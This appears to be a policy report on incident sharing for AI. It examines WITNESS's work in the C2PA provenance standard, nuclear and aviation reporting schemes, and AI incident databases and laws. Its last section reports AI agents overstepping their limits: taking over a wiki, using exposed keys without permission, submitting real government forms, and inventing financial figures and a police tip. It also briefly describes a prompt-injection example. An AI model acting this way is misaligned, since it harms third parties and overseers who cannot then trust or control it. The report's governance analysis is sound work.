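Access Now is missing from the current list of partners, as are the rights groups Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The list does not include reasons, and they may have left because of other priorities or a shortage of staff. The American Civil Liberties Union, Article 19 and WITNESS remain.

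### What the C2PA standard records

Suppose a woman films a violent arrest on a phone that supports the C2PA standard. The phone can record the time, the place and the device in a "manifest", a list of statements about the video. It signs the manifest digitally, with a certificate that identifies the signer, and ties it to the video with a hash. If somebody alters the video, the hash no longer matches. If she shortens the video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a record of the cut.

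A newspaper can use this history to check that the video came from a camera and not from an AI image generator, though the history does not prove that a caption is true. But the police could read the same history and learn where she was standing or who she is.

These risks matter more as the standard spreads, because a mistake in its text could end up in many products. Camera, phone and software makers have begun to use the standard, and an ISO standard based on it is in preparation.

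### Members and votes

The C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which also hosts Appia. The C2PA's three membership classes have different rights. The table combines the prices from a presentation by the C2PA (2025) with the voting rules from an earlier Joint Development Foundation membership agreement.

| Class | Price | How to join | Vote in working groups | Vote on the final text |
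|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | $27,000 | By invitation | Yes | Yes |
| General | $5,000 | By application | Yes | No |
| Contributor | Free | Open to all | No | No |

The two paid classes also require Linux Foundation membership, which costs extra. Non-profits have a cheaper tier. Contributors can join only the working groups that the Steering Committee opens to them, but under the earlier agreement even contributors could submit a first draft of a document, and the working group then decided whether to take it up.

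WITNESS is one of 37 general members on the C2PA's member list of November 2026, and appears to be the only human-rights group among them. The Partnership on AI, whose board is half non-profit, is a contributor and has no vote. The C2PA tries to decide by consensus, and otherwise needs three-quarters of the votes. If all 48 steering and general members, including WITNESS, cast one vote each in a working group, it would take 36 votes to approve a text and 13 to block it.

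The Steering Committee, which approves the final text, has 11 members, including Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A decision needs nine votes, so any three members can block it. The BBC is on the committee, but no civil-society group is.

Appealing against a Steering Committee decision may have become harder. The earlier agreement did not limit who could appeal or on what grounds, and it required the chair to reply in writing. In an unofficial copy of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), only steering members can appeal, and only over procedural errors. If the copy is accurate, WITNESS can no longer appeal against the substance of a decision.

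### WITNESS's way in

WITNESS had worked on media authentication for years before the C2PA existed. From 2012, it worked with the Guardian Project on tools for recording and checking digital evidence, such as ProofMode. It held workshops on deepfakes in Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa, and in 2019 published a report on 14 problems to solve before authentication systems spread. It also contributed to a paper that helped prepare for the coalition.

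WITNESS joined the C2PA when it formed in 2021, while the members were still writing its basic rules. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) gives WITNESS's own account of what followed. WITNESS helped write the Guiding Principles, which require a review of the specifications for possible abuse and threats to human rights. When a later proposal raised a privacy problem, WITNESS could cite a rule the companies had already accepted instead of arguing again that privacy mattered.

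WITNESS also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The task force looks for security weaknesses and studies how people could misuse the standard, and WITNESS leads the work on misuse. Its assessment lists 38 possible harms in four groups: loss of access to important services, violations of human rights, damage to society and democracy, and physical or psychological injury. For each harm, it proposes a change to the specification, advice to companies, or non-technical action.

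The evidence came partly from people a committee of engineers might not have consulted. Gregory's *WITNESS and the C2PA Harms and Misuse Assessment Process* (2021) describes feedback sessions with activists, journalists and disinformation experts from different parts of the world. WITNESS later held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment also drew on known cases, such as laws that make journalists register their identity on social media and the use of data from the dating app Grindr to expose gay people.

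### Identity and other design choices

WITNESS wanted use of the standard to be optional and users to control their privacy. It did not want creators to be required to identify themselves. In December 2021, the C2PA published a table that matched possible harms with features of version 1.0.

| Possible harm | In version 1.0 | Left to advice or later work |
|---|---|---|
| Creators reveal who they are | Anonymous and pseudonymous signatures | Screens that let creators preview what they will share |
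| People cannot afford a certificate | Creators can make their own | Simpler versions for older devices |
| A video gives away a location | Creators can opt in and remove details | Clear consent before software collects information |
| A copy leads back to details that the creator removed | The matching method is optional | A person checks each match |
| Governments make provenance records compulsory | Use is optional under the standard | Lobbying against such laws |
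| Tools leave out smaller languages | No localisation rules yet | Rules planned for a later version |

The fourth harm involves "soft binding", which lets software find a manifest after it has been separated from its file. If the woman in the example removed her location but an online store kept the earlier manifest, a match could reveal her location again. The specification does not let soft binding replace the hash that ties a manifest to its exact file. However, having a person check each match is recommended but not required.

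The features in the middle column closely match WITNESS's requests, but the table doesn't show which of them the companies would have adopted anyway. Gregory credits other members with championing several of the same concerns. WITNESS's role in the principles and the task force is easier to confirm than its effect on any single feature.

Refusals are harder to trace, because neither of WITNESS's accounts mentions a specific request that the coalition turned down. One reason may be the membership agreement, which bars members from publishing what they learn in the work unless the Steering Committee or the working group approves. WITNESS can still say what it wanted, but it may need permission to reveal who opposed it.

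### From the specification to the products

A company can follow the C2PA standard and still undo some of its privacy protections. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) confirm that the specifications let people remove some sensitive details and call for users to opt in. They warn that products could override both. A camera maker might turn on the recording of provenance data by default, or an employer might require its photographers to sign with their names.

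Use of C2PA can also become less optional over time because, as Kaye and Dixon point out, the absence of C2PA data can make content look less trustworthy. If most news photographs carried a record, editors might doubt the pictures of an activist who left it out for safety. Their review also describes how the handling of identity has moved out of the core specification into related work, where a harms assessment limited to the core text would miss problems.

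WITNESS therefore wants oversight of the finished products. When the C2PA decided to certify products, WITNESS proposed a body to deal with those that follow the specification but harm people. The body could recommend measures such as withdrawing a product's certificate. It would be independent of the C2PA and the companies, have members from different regions, and publish its rules. In June 2025, it was still only a proposal. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it too early to tell whether the coalition would give the assessment's recommendations real priority over commercial pressure.

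A year later, WITNESS launched a report in Geneva with seven scenarios in which people use provenance technology for surveillance, profiling or exposing someone's identity. WITNESS repeated that technical standards alone would not prevent these uses. It was still publicly criticising the technology after five years in the coalition.

### A general forum and a specific text

WITNESS can point to more results than Access Now could, although it had no vote on the final text. A plausible explanation is that their tasks differed. WITNESS could link a possible harm to a feature that engineers had to design anyway, such as the signature, and anyone can now check the published specification for the result. Access Now hoped to change companies' general behavior, and the Partnership had no document that its members had to follow.

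Two cases can't establish that the task made the difference, because too much else differed. WITNESS arrived at the start with almost ten years of work on the subject, while Access Now joined about three years after the Partnership's founding. The requests also differed. A company can allow anonymous signing and still sell its camera, but a ban on facial recognition removes a product from the market. WITNESS's proposal for an independent body would demand more of companies than its earlier requests, since they could lose certificates, and by 2025 the group had made the least progress on it. How much a request demands of companies may matter as much as where an organisation makes it.

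The sources also make the contrast look sharper. A resignation letter naturally focuses on what went wrong, and an organisation that still co-chairs a task force has reasons to describe its participation as useful. WITNESS does, however, call its influence on outcomes uncertain. It also belongs to the Partnership, so it evidently sees some value in both kinds of body. The Partnership's framework for synthetic media shows that a general forum can also produce a specific text.

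A group that can spare only one specialist should probably ask to be responsible for a specific document before the members settle the draft, and ask for a written reply to each of its recommendations. The C2PA's table of harms is close to such a reply because it separates what the specification covers from what the coalition left for later.

### Company money

The Partnership on AI received 53 per cent of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy. Six of the founding companies had supported it with multi-year grants, and for-profit partners contribute yearly. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as gifts for general use, which companies cannot reserve for projects that suit them. This rule helps prevent companies from buying a particular result, but a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still stop giving.

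In May 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund, and described itself as one of the "civil society organizations" receiving money. The label is reasonable for a non-profit with rights groups on its partner list. But companies supply more than half of its income, which matters when counting civil-society voices at the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where the Partnership has liaison status.

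Access Now did not cite the Partnership's funding as a reason for leaving, and it did not discuss its own funding in its letter. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory call WITNESS's resources for the C2PA work adequate "though still insufficient". They acknowledge outside support but do not discuss whether any of the coalition's companies helped pay for the work. This matters to readers of the harms assessment because a co-chair who depended on a camera maker's grant would find it harder to recommend withdrawing that company's certificate. The C2PA could list in each new edition of the assessment who paid for the consultations and the co-chairs' time.

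## Regulators and public agencies in nuclear and aviation incident sharing

WITNESS could work on the C2PA standard without reading any company's account of its own failures. An observer at an incident exchange would need such accounts, and two long-running American schemes have rules on who may see them. Nuclear operators run one and let their regulator see part of what it collects. In the aviation scheme, the reports go to NASA, which the airlines do not control.

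### How nuclear operators review each other

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after an accident damaged the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. INPO describes its own work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

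The industry controls INPO. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and the heads of member companies, and members' dues provide most of a yearly budget of about $110 million. Members also lend staff to INPO for 18 to 24 months at a time. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry, including scientists, educators and business executives, advises the board. INPO does not mention council seats for governments, labour unions or public-interest groups.

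About every two years, INPO staff and employees of other plants visit each plant to evaluate it. They compare its work in 15 areas with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than federal rules. The company receives a written report and an overall score, and INPO later checks whether it has corrected the weaknesses. Between visits, INPO analysts follow each plant's data for early signs of decline.

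Members also send INPO information about equipment failures and other events. In the early 1980s, American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and screening them all would have been too expensive for any one company, according to an NRC document from that time. INPO screens the reports centrally and warns every member about the important ones. When it sees a harmful trend, it can issue recommendations that become standards for the whole industry, as it did in 2014 after a rise in significant engineering events.

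INPO cannot fine a weak operator, so it increases the pressure in steps. Its chief executive can speak to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board. If the company still does not respond, INPO may suspend its membership. Poor results can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because members of the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have told INPO to give the insurer copies of its evaluation reports.

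The companies accept this treatment because an accident at one plant can damage them all. Joseph Rees titled his study of the industry after Three Mile Island *Hostages of Each Other*. This motive is weaker for AI companies. If one company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, its competitors may win the hospital's business, although a serious enough incident could bring new restrictions on all of them.

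### What the regulator may read, keep and watch

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO lets the regulator observe some of INPO's work. The two sides have revised the agreement since, including in December 2022, but the NRC's 2026 report still lists the main forms of access. The table shows the 2007 terms and what reached the public.

| INPO's material or activity | What NRC staff may do | What the public gets |
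|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report on one plant | Read it at the plant or, for managers, at INPO's offices in Atlanta | Nothing |
| Reports on events and their lessons | Keep them on the agency's internal network | Nothing |
| Performance figures | Keep selected figures, but check them with the plant before making a decision about it | Radiation doses at each plant and results for the whole industry |
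| Evaluation visit to a plant | Watch it, if the plant agrees | Nothing |
| Meetings of the board that accredits training | Attend some of them, but not the closed deliberations | The NRC's conclusions about training |

The insurer receives copies of the evaluation reports, but the NRC has to read them on site. This makes leaks less likely and means the NRC has no copy that outsiders could request. It also makes it harder for the agency to compare many plants over several years.

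NRC inspectors do not normally observe INPO evaluations in the region where they work. The agreement gives no reason, but employees may speak more freely if the observer does not inspect their plant. An AI exchange could use the same rule to admit a regulator's technical staff while keeping out the officials who investigate its members.

To illustrate when the regulator would act, suppose an INPO team finds that a plant has skipped a federally required test of its backup generator. The team also notices that the night shift leaves poor notes for the morning shift, which breaks no rule.

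INPO would tell the plant's managers about the skipped test so they could report it. If they did not, INPO's policy would require it to make sure the NRC found out. The NRC would then apply its enforcement policy for violations that companies discover themselves.

INPO would deal with the poor notes itself. An NRC inspector might read about them in the evaluation report, but under the agreement the NRC pursues INPO's findings only when a significant safety problem leaves it "no other reasonable alternative". The agreement restricts the NRC's role and creates no new duty to act. It is not legally binding, so the NRC may depart from it whenever it thinks its responsibilities require doing so.

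The agreement also lets either side withhold early or privileged information, but once the holder has verified it and a major safety conclusion depends on it, the holder must take steps to lift the restriction. A similar clause would be useful in SAFE, where a company might otherwise describe its investigation as unfinished for months.

### Votes for people the regulator nominates

The NRC has more influence over training. Federal rules require plants to train their workers systematically, and the NRC accepts accreditation by INPO's training academy as one way to comply. A separate board decides whether to grant, renew or withdraw accreditation. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC nominates experienced people from outside its staff to serve on this board as full voting members.

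This arrangement lets a public agency influence who makes the decisions without endorsing those decisions through its own vote. The agreement does not specify how many members the NRC may nominate, so it does not establish how much weight those members have.

The NRC uses its access. According to its *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023), NRC staff attended 19 of the accrediting board's 20 meetings between May 2022 and May 2023. They also observed an accreditation team's visit to the Quad Cities plant.

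The agency also had evidence from its own inspections. In about a year, it carried out more than 500 inspections of the continuing training of reactor operators. In 2022, it made 425 inspection findings across all subjects. It linked six of them to training and considered all six to be of very low safety significance. An agency that observed an AI exchange but had no inspectors could not check in this way whether the exchange was missing problems.

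Public-interest groups worried that the NRC might come to rely too much on INPO. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition opposed to a nuclear plant in New York State, complained to a senator that the NRC had transferred some of its monitoring to INPO. It objected that INPO did not have to share its findings with the regulator and barred the release of its reports to the public. The 2007 agreement partly addresses the first objection. But it also says that the NRC intends to reduce inspections that duplicate INPO's evaluations, which would leave the public more dependent on reports it cannot read.

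A similar division exists internationally. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an organisation of operators, carries out peer reviews, and INPO runs one of its four regional centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members are states, is separate and has its own review teams. INPO's centre works with the IAEA so that their approaches to operational safety fit together. A multilateral institution can cooperate on methods in this way without access to the operators' confidential reviews.

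### Whether INPO made plants safer

Rees's account, based on well over 100 interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change. According to INPO's own recent figures, the typical American plant is now available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to record lows.

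INPO acknowledges that sudden reactor shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. It also wants to halve the number of serious events from their 2021 level, and admits that this is proving difficult.

Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare with its members. This makes it hard to tell how much of the long improvement INPO caused.

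Ownership explains part of the improvement. Around the turn of the century, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors' safety records before and after the sales, using the unsold reactors to account for general trends, and found that safety improved under the new owners. INPO's members included both kinds of owner, so membership alone cannot explain the difference.

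Her explanation, in a summary for LSE (2014), is that an independent producer loses profits when an unsafe event shuts its plant, while a utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests a political explanation, that plants became safer when the industry lost the favourable treatment regulators and politicians had given it after 1954.

These explanations are compatible with Rees's. INPO probably helped, but plant owners also faced a regulator's inspectors and lost money when a plant closed. INPO's record is therefore weaker evidence that a voluntary AI exchange would help if its members faced neither pressure.

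### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

The NRC's access to INPO's reports led to a long dispute over whether the public could read them too. INPO had voluntarily shared them with the agency since 1982, on condition that the NRC not release them without INPO's consent, according to Cowen's summary of the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer organisation, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from American federal agencies. The NRC refused in 1984, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. The group then sued, according to Edwards's 1991 opinion for the appeals court in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*.

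At the time, courts in Washington, D.C. judged confidentiality by a test from a 1974 case. An agency could withhold a company's information if releasing it would either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The lower court ruled for the NRC twice, and the appeals court reversed it both times. In its second ruling, the lower court accepted that disclosure would make the NRC less effective by creating "antagonism", according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991). The full appeals court then set aside the second reversal and heard the case itself.

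On 21 August 1992, the court ruled for the NRC. It kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government but created a simpler rule for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this condition, so the NRC could withhold them. The reports drew on candid comments by plant employees, and the court also recognised the provider's private interest in confidentiality, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) explains. In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the Department of Justice reported.

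The rule treats voluntary and required reports differently because a company can stop volunteering reports if the government publishes them, but it can't stop submitting reports the law requires. But the rule also gives an agency a reason to leave reporting voluntary, since voluntary reports are easier to keep secret. Protection depends on how the provider usually treats such information, not on the report's contents, so a report about a serious danger gets the same protection as one about a minor fault.

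The Supreme Court changed the wider law in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether such a promise is always necessary.

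INPO's reports would probably meet both conditions, so the decision made them no easier to obtain. The decision matters more for information that companies must submit, because a requester can no longer defeat a claim of confidentiality by arguing that publication would do the company no serious commercial harm.

These rulings ease much of the companies' fear that a journalist could obtain their files from a federal agency observing an AI incident exchange. The companies would have to keep the reports private themselves, and the agency should promise confidentiality in writing. A foreign government or an American state would apply its own law. A consumer group is not a federal agency, so nobody could use the Act to demand its notes.

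The NRC could thus read INPO's reports on the public's behalf, but the public could not read them or check how well the agency used them. The agreement partly makes up for this by requiring public minutes of the two organisations' regular coordination meetings, including a list of participants and a summary of each discussion. In June 2023, the public could also go online to follow a meeting on training, according to Miller's *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues*. An agency observing SAFE could publish similar minutes and a yearly account of its work without revealing what any company had reported.

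### NASA's reporting system for aviation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a dangerous experience in flight and told their company, but they had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). About six weeks later, a TWA aircraft crashed in similar circumstances.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA funds the system and provides protection from penalties, and NASA runs it.

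Suppose a pilot turns onto a closed taxiway because the painted warning has faded. She can report the mistake to NASA online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience read her report within five working days. If an air traffic controller has reported the same event, the analysts combine the two accounts. They may telephone her to clarify a detail.

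When NASA has finished with a report, it returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof that she reported. It removes identifying details from its records, including the names of companies, and destroys the original report. The anonymous version can then go into a public database. NASA claims that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The pilot also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule if it learns of the event from another source, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

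- Her mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

These conditions reward honesty without protecting reckless or incompetent pilots. The time limit also means NASA usually hears about an event while people still remember it.

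### Alerts and report volumes

NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, but it sends an anonymous alert to an organisation that can correct it, such as an airport or the FAA, and discusses some alerts with the FAA in a monthly call. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an "X" on a stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

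The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. From 2014 to 2023, it received roughly 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Reports that don't lead to alerts are still useful because researchers can look for patterns in them.

NASA called the high number of ASRS reports in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the total alone is not enough to establish it, because reports can increase when people trust the system more, when there are more flights or when flying becomes more dangerous. A rise in reports to an AI exchange in its first years might also be good news, but it would be just as hard to interpret.

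The public database is also incomplete. NASA classifies every report broadly but fully analyses only some. An older InvestigateWest article put the share of fully processed reports at only 20 per cent, and in it the system's director complained that funding had been flat since 1997. That share may have changed, but outsiders still cannot use the database to calculate how often a particular mistake happens.

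The public gets far more information from NASA than from INPO. Anyone can search NASA's anonymous reports, and people had done so more than 332,000 times by the end of 2023. NASA's staff also search the database on request, and from 2014 to 2023 they did so 58 times for the FAA, 43 times for airlines and 12 times for the media.

### How far the aviation model fits SAFE

NASA's system deals mainly with incidents and hazards. Its protection from penalties does not cover accidents, and NASA depends on others to respond. The Linux Foundation's description of the system as a way to "analyze and respond to flight accidents" is therefore not quite accurate.

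More importantly, a public agency runs the aviation system, whereas companies would run SAFE. Airlines can support NASA's work and request data, but they have no vote on which reports lead to an alert. In SAFE, the government would be the observer. NASA's example therefore supports confidential reporting, but not the claim that an industry can safely run such a system itself. INPO is the closer precedent for an industry-run system, and it works alongside a powerful regulator.

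Another difference is that SAFE would receive reports from the companies involved, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline. The airline therefore cannot remove embarrassing details first. SAFE could come closer to its model by also accepting reports from individual engineers, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators.

Removing names from reports works better in aviation, where many of the 100,000 reports a year describe similar mistakes by pilots, than it would among a few well-known AI developers. SAFE also could not safely copy NASA's practice of destroying the original reports, because the logs may be the only evidence of what an AI agent did. In aviation, an airport can still inspect a faded marking after the report about it is destroyed.

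NASA has also served as a neutral public agency for American railways, running a confidential reporting system under agreements between the rail regulator and individual companies. AI developers could sign similar agreements with a public agency that has no power to punish them, and SAFE could then use the agency's anonymous reports in its technical work.

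## Public incident reporting alongside the industry schemes

AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system for aviation, so people outside AI companies have compiled records of incidents from what journalists, researchers and the companies publish. Laws in Europe and California now also require some reports, and the White House is designing a reporting process. An observer at an industry scheme could use all of these to check what the scheme's members tell it.

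### Databases built from published reports

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news stories about AI failures and group those that cover the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed. In 2025, it published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, so that countries could record cases in the same way.

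Anyone can submit a published account to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. Within a few years of its launch, the database had collected more than 2,000 reports. These covered a smaller number of incidents, because a well-known case can have dozens of reports.

Both projects can collect an event only if somebody has made it public. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 500 people and none of them learns why, there is no article to collect. Near misses are even less likely to appear, since they have no victim to complain. The totals are also hard to interpret, because they can rise when AI causes more harm or when journalists become more interested in AI.

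Even so, the databases have an advantage over a company-run exchange, because no vendor decides what goes into them. They can also include harms unrelated to security. A consumer group with a seat at SAFE could use such cases to argue for a longer list of reportable events.

### The abandoned wiki

Outsiders sometimes find an incident before the company discloses it. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for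 future cases.

The researchers could get the evidence without a seat on any committee because the agents had written to a public website that kept its old pages. If the agents had written to a private server, only its owner and OpenAI would have had the evidence.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its rules for reporting misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developers did not intend. The rules appeared in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on its models' behaviour. Any employee can flag a case and ask for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A published report covers what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the problem. Complex cases go to a "Large Investigation" track, particularly if they involve third parties, according to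 The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

The first reports contain details that no news search could have found. In one case, a model looked for exposed access keys and used them without permission to try to find a company's earnings. When that failed, it invented the figures. OpenAI can now publish reports before it has fixed a problem, which should make them more timely.

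But OpenAI warned that the six cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Readers also cannot tell how many cases employees flagged or why the company withheld the others. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Those outsiders could reasonably start by asking for a yearly count of flagged, published and rejected cases.

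### One incident in three records

An incident record depends heavily on who writes it, as a case involving Anthropic shows. The company was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

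The table compares what an outsider could learn from each kind of record. The last column assumes the company sent the sort of evidence requested in the SAFE draft.

| Question | Public database | Company's published report | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose website was it? | The State Department's, from press reports | Anthropic did not name it | Named, unless redacted |
| Why did the model do it? | The explanation that journalists repeat | Anthropic's own explanation | Instructions and logs that a reviewer can compare with the explanation |
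| When did staff first notice? | Known only if somebody reveals it | The company chooses whether to include it | The times of alerts and of any human response |
| Has it happened elsewhere? | Similar cases that became public | Other cases at the same company | Similar reports from other members |

A State Department official said that the model had submitted one application in May and the other 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. If staff had noticed the first application in May, they might have prevented the rest. A public database could list both dates, but only the company's monitoring records could show whether anyone had seen the May application at the time.

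The State Department could also check the account independently, because its own systems received the forms. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive similarly advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs from the system it reached. Public agencies, hospitals and banks hold many such logs, so they could give an industry scheme evidence that the developer does not have, without needing access to anyone else's files.

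### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises its deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares them with the rules in the two American states.

| | EU code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
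|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI notified the EU authorities | Officials said it fell below the threshold | Too early to apply |

The EU code gives outsiders the most to use. Companies that sign it must watch the media, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report them. A researcher can therefore bring a case to a company's attention by documenting it in the AI Incident Database. The company must also update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send them a final report within 60 days after that, but the public has no similar right to read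 these reports.

These deadlines can't help much if a company does not know what its models have done. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. If a law had required the company to report the tip within 72 hours of discovery, the report would have been due on 1 October, 75 days after the event. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of its agents' breach there, according to the same TechRadar article. A duty to monitor agents and keep their logs would shorten such delays more than a tighter reporting deadline would.

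GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, finds that current regimes do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, independent parties investigate them, or other developers learn from them. His main example is the Hugging Face breach. California's law did not require a report. The EU received one, but its rules required neither an outside investigation nor a routine way to share the lessons.

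Kara wants the law to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and specific rules on which data companies must keep. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. A pilot "safe harbor" would give companies some protection if they reported early and candidly.

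New York's law has a different gap. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that it covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. But a model that cost little to train can also do harm if somebody gives it control of a computer. And a developer that releases a model for anyone to download can no longer see what people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also warn that the law gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

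### The White House accord and the federal process

The federal government has so far relied mainly on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will keep models from entering systems unexpectedly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

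An external auditor could find incidents that the company missed, but none of these milestones gives a consumer group, a foreign government or even a federal agency the right to read the auditor's findings.

In October, the new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies that they had to report incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that failed to report. The task force then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a way for companies to notify federal officials.

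On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published explicitly voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Neither definition requires harm to anyone outside the company.

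The definition of a control incident leaves out events in which an attacker tricked the agent. For example, a hidden instruction on a web page might make a shopping assistant reveal a customer's address. This would harm the customer, and the AI Incident Database could list it, but it would not count as a control incident. An observer comparing federal figures with a public database would have to allow for this difference, or might wrongly conclude that companies were hiding cases.

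The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also share details with the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. As with the similar condition in the SAFE draft, it is unclear who would overrule a company that decided publication was inappropriate.

Outsiders may have a better chance of influencing the next version. NIST plans a "community of interest" on AI incidents, in which participants would exchange lessons and help choose topics for guidance. The plan follows a workshop with more than 400 participants, including some from civil society, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The task force is also supposed to coordinate how the government deals with consumers and public-interest groups, but the announcement in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation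 of Super Intelligence Force* gives them no defined role in the reporting process.

The head of the task force, Jay Clayton, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force had 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027.

### Proposals across borders

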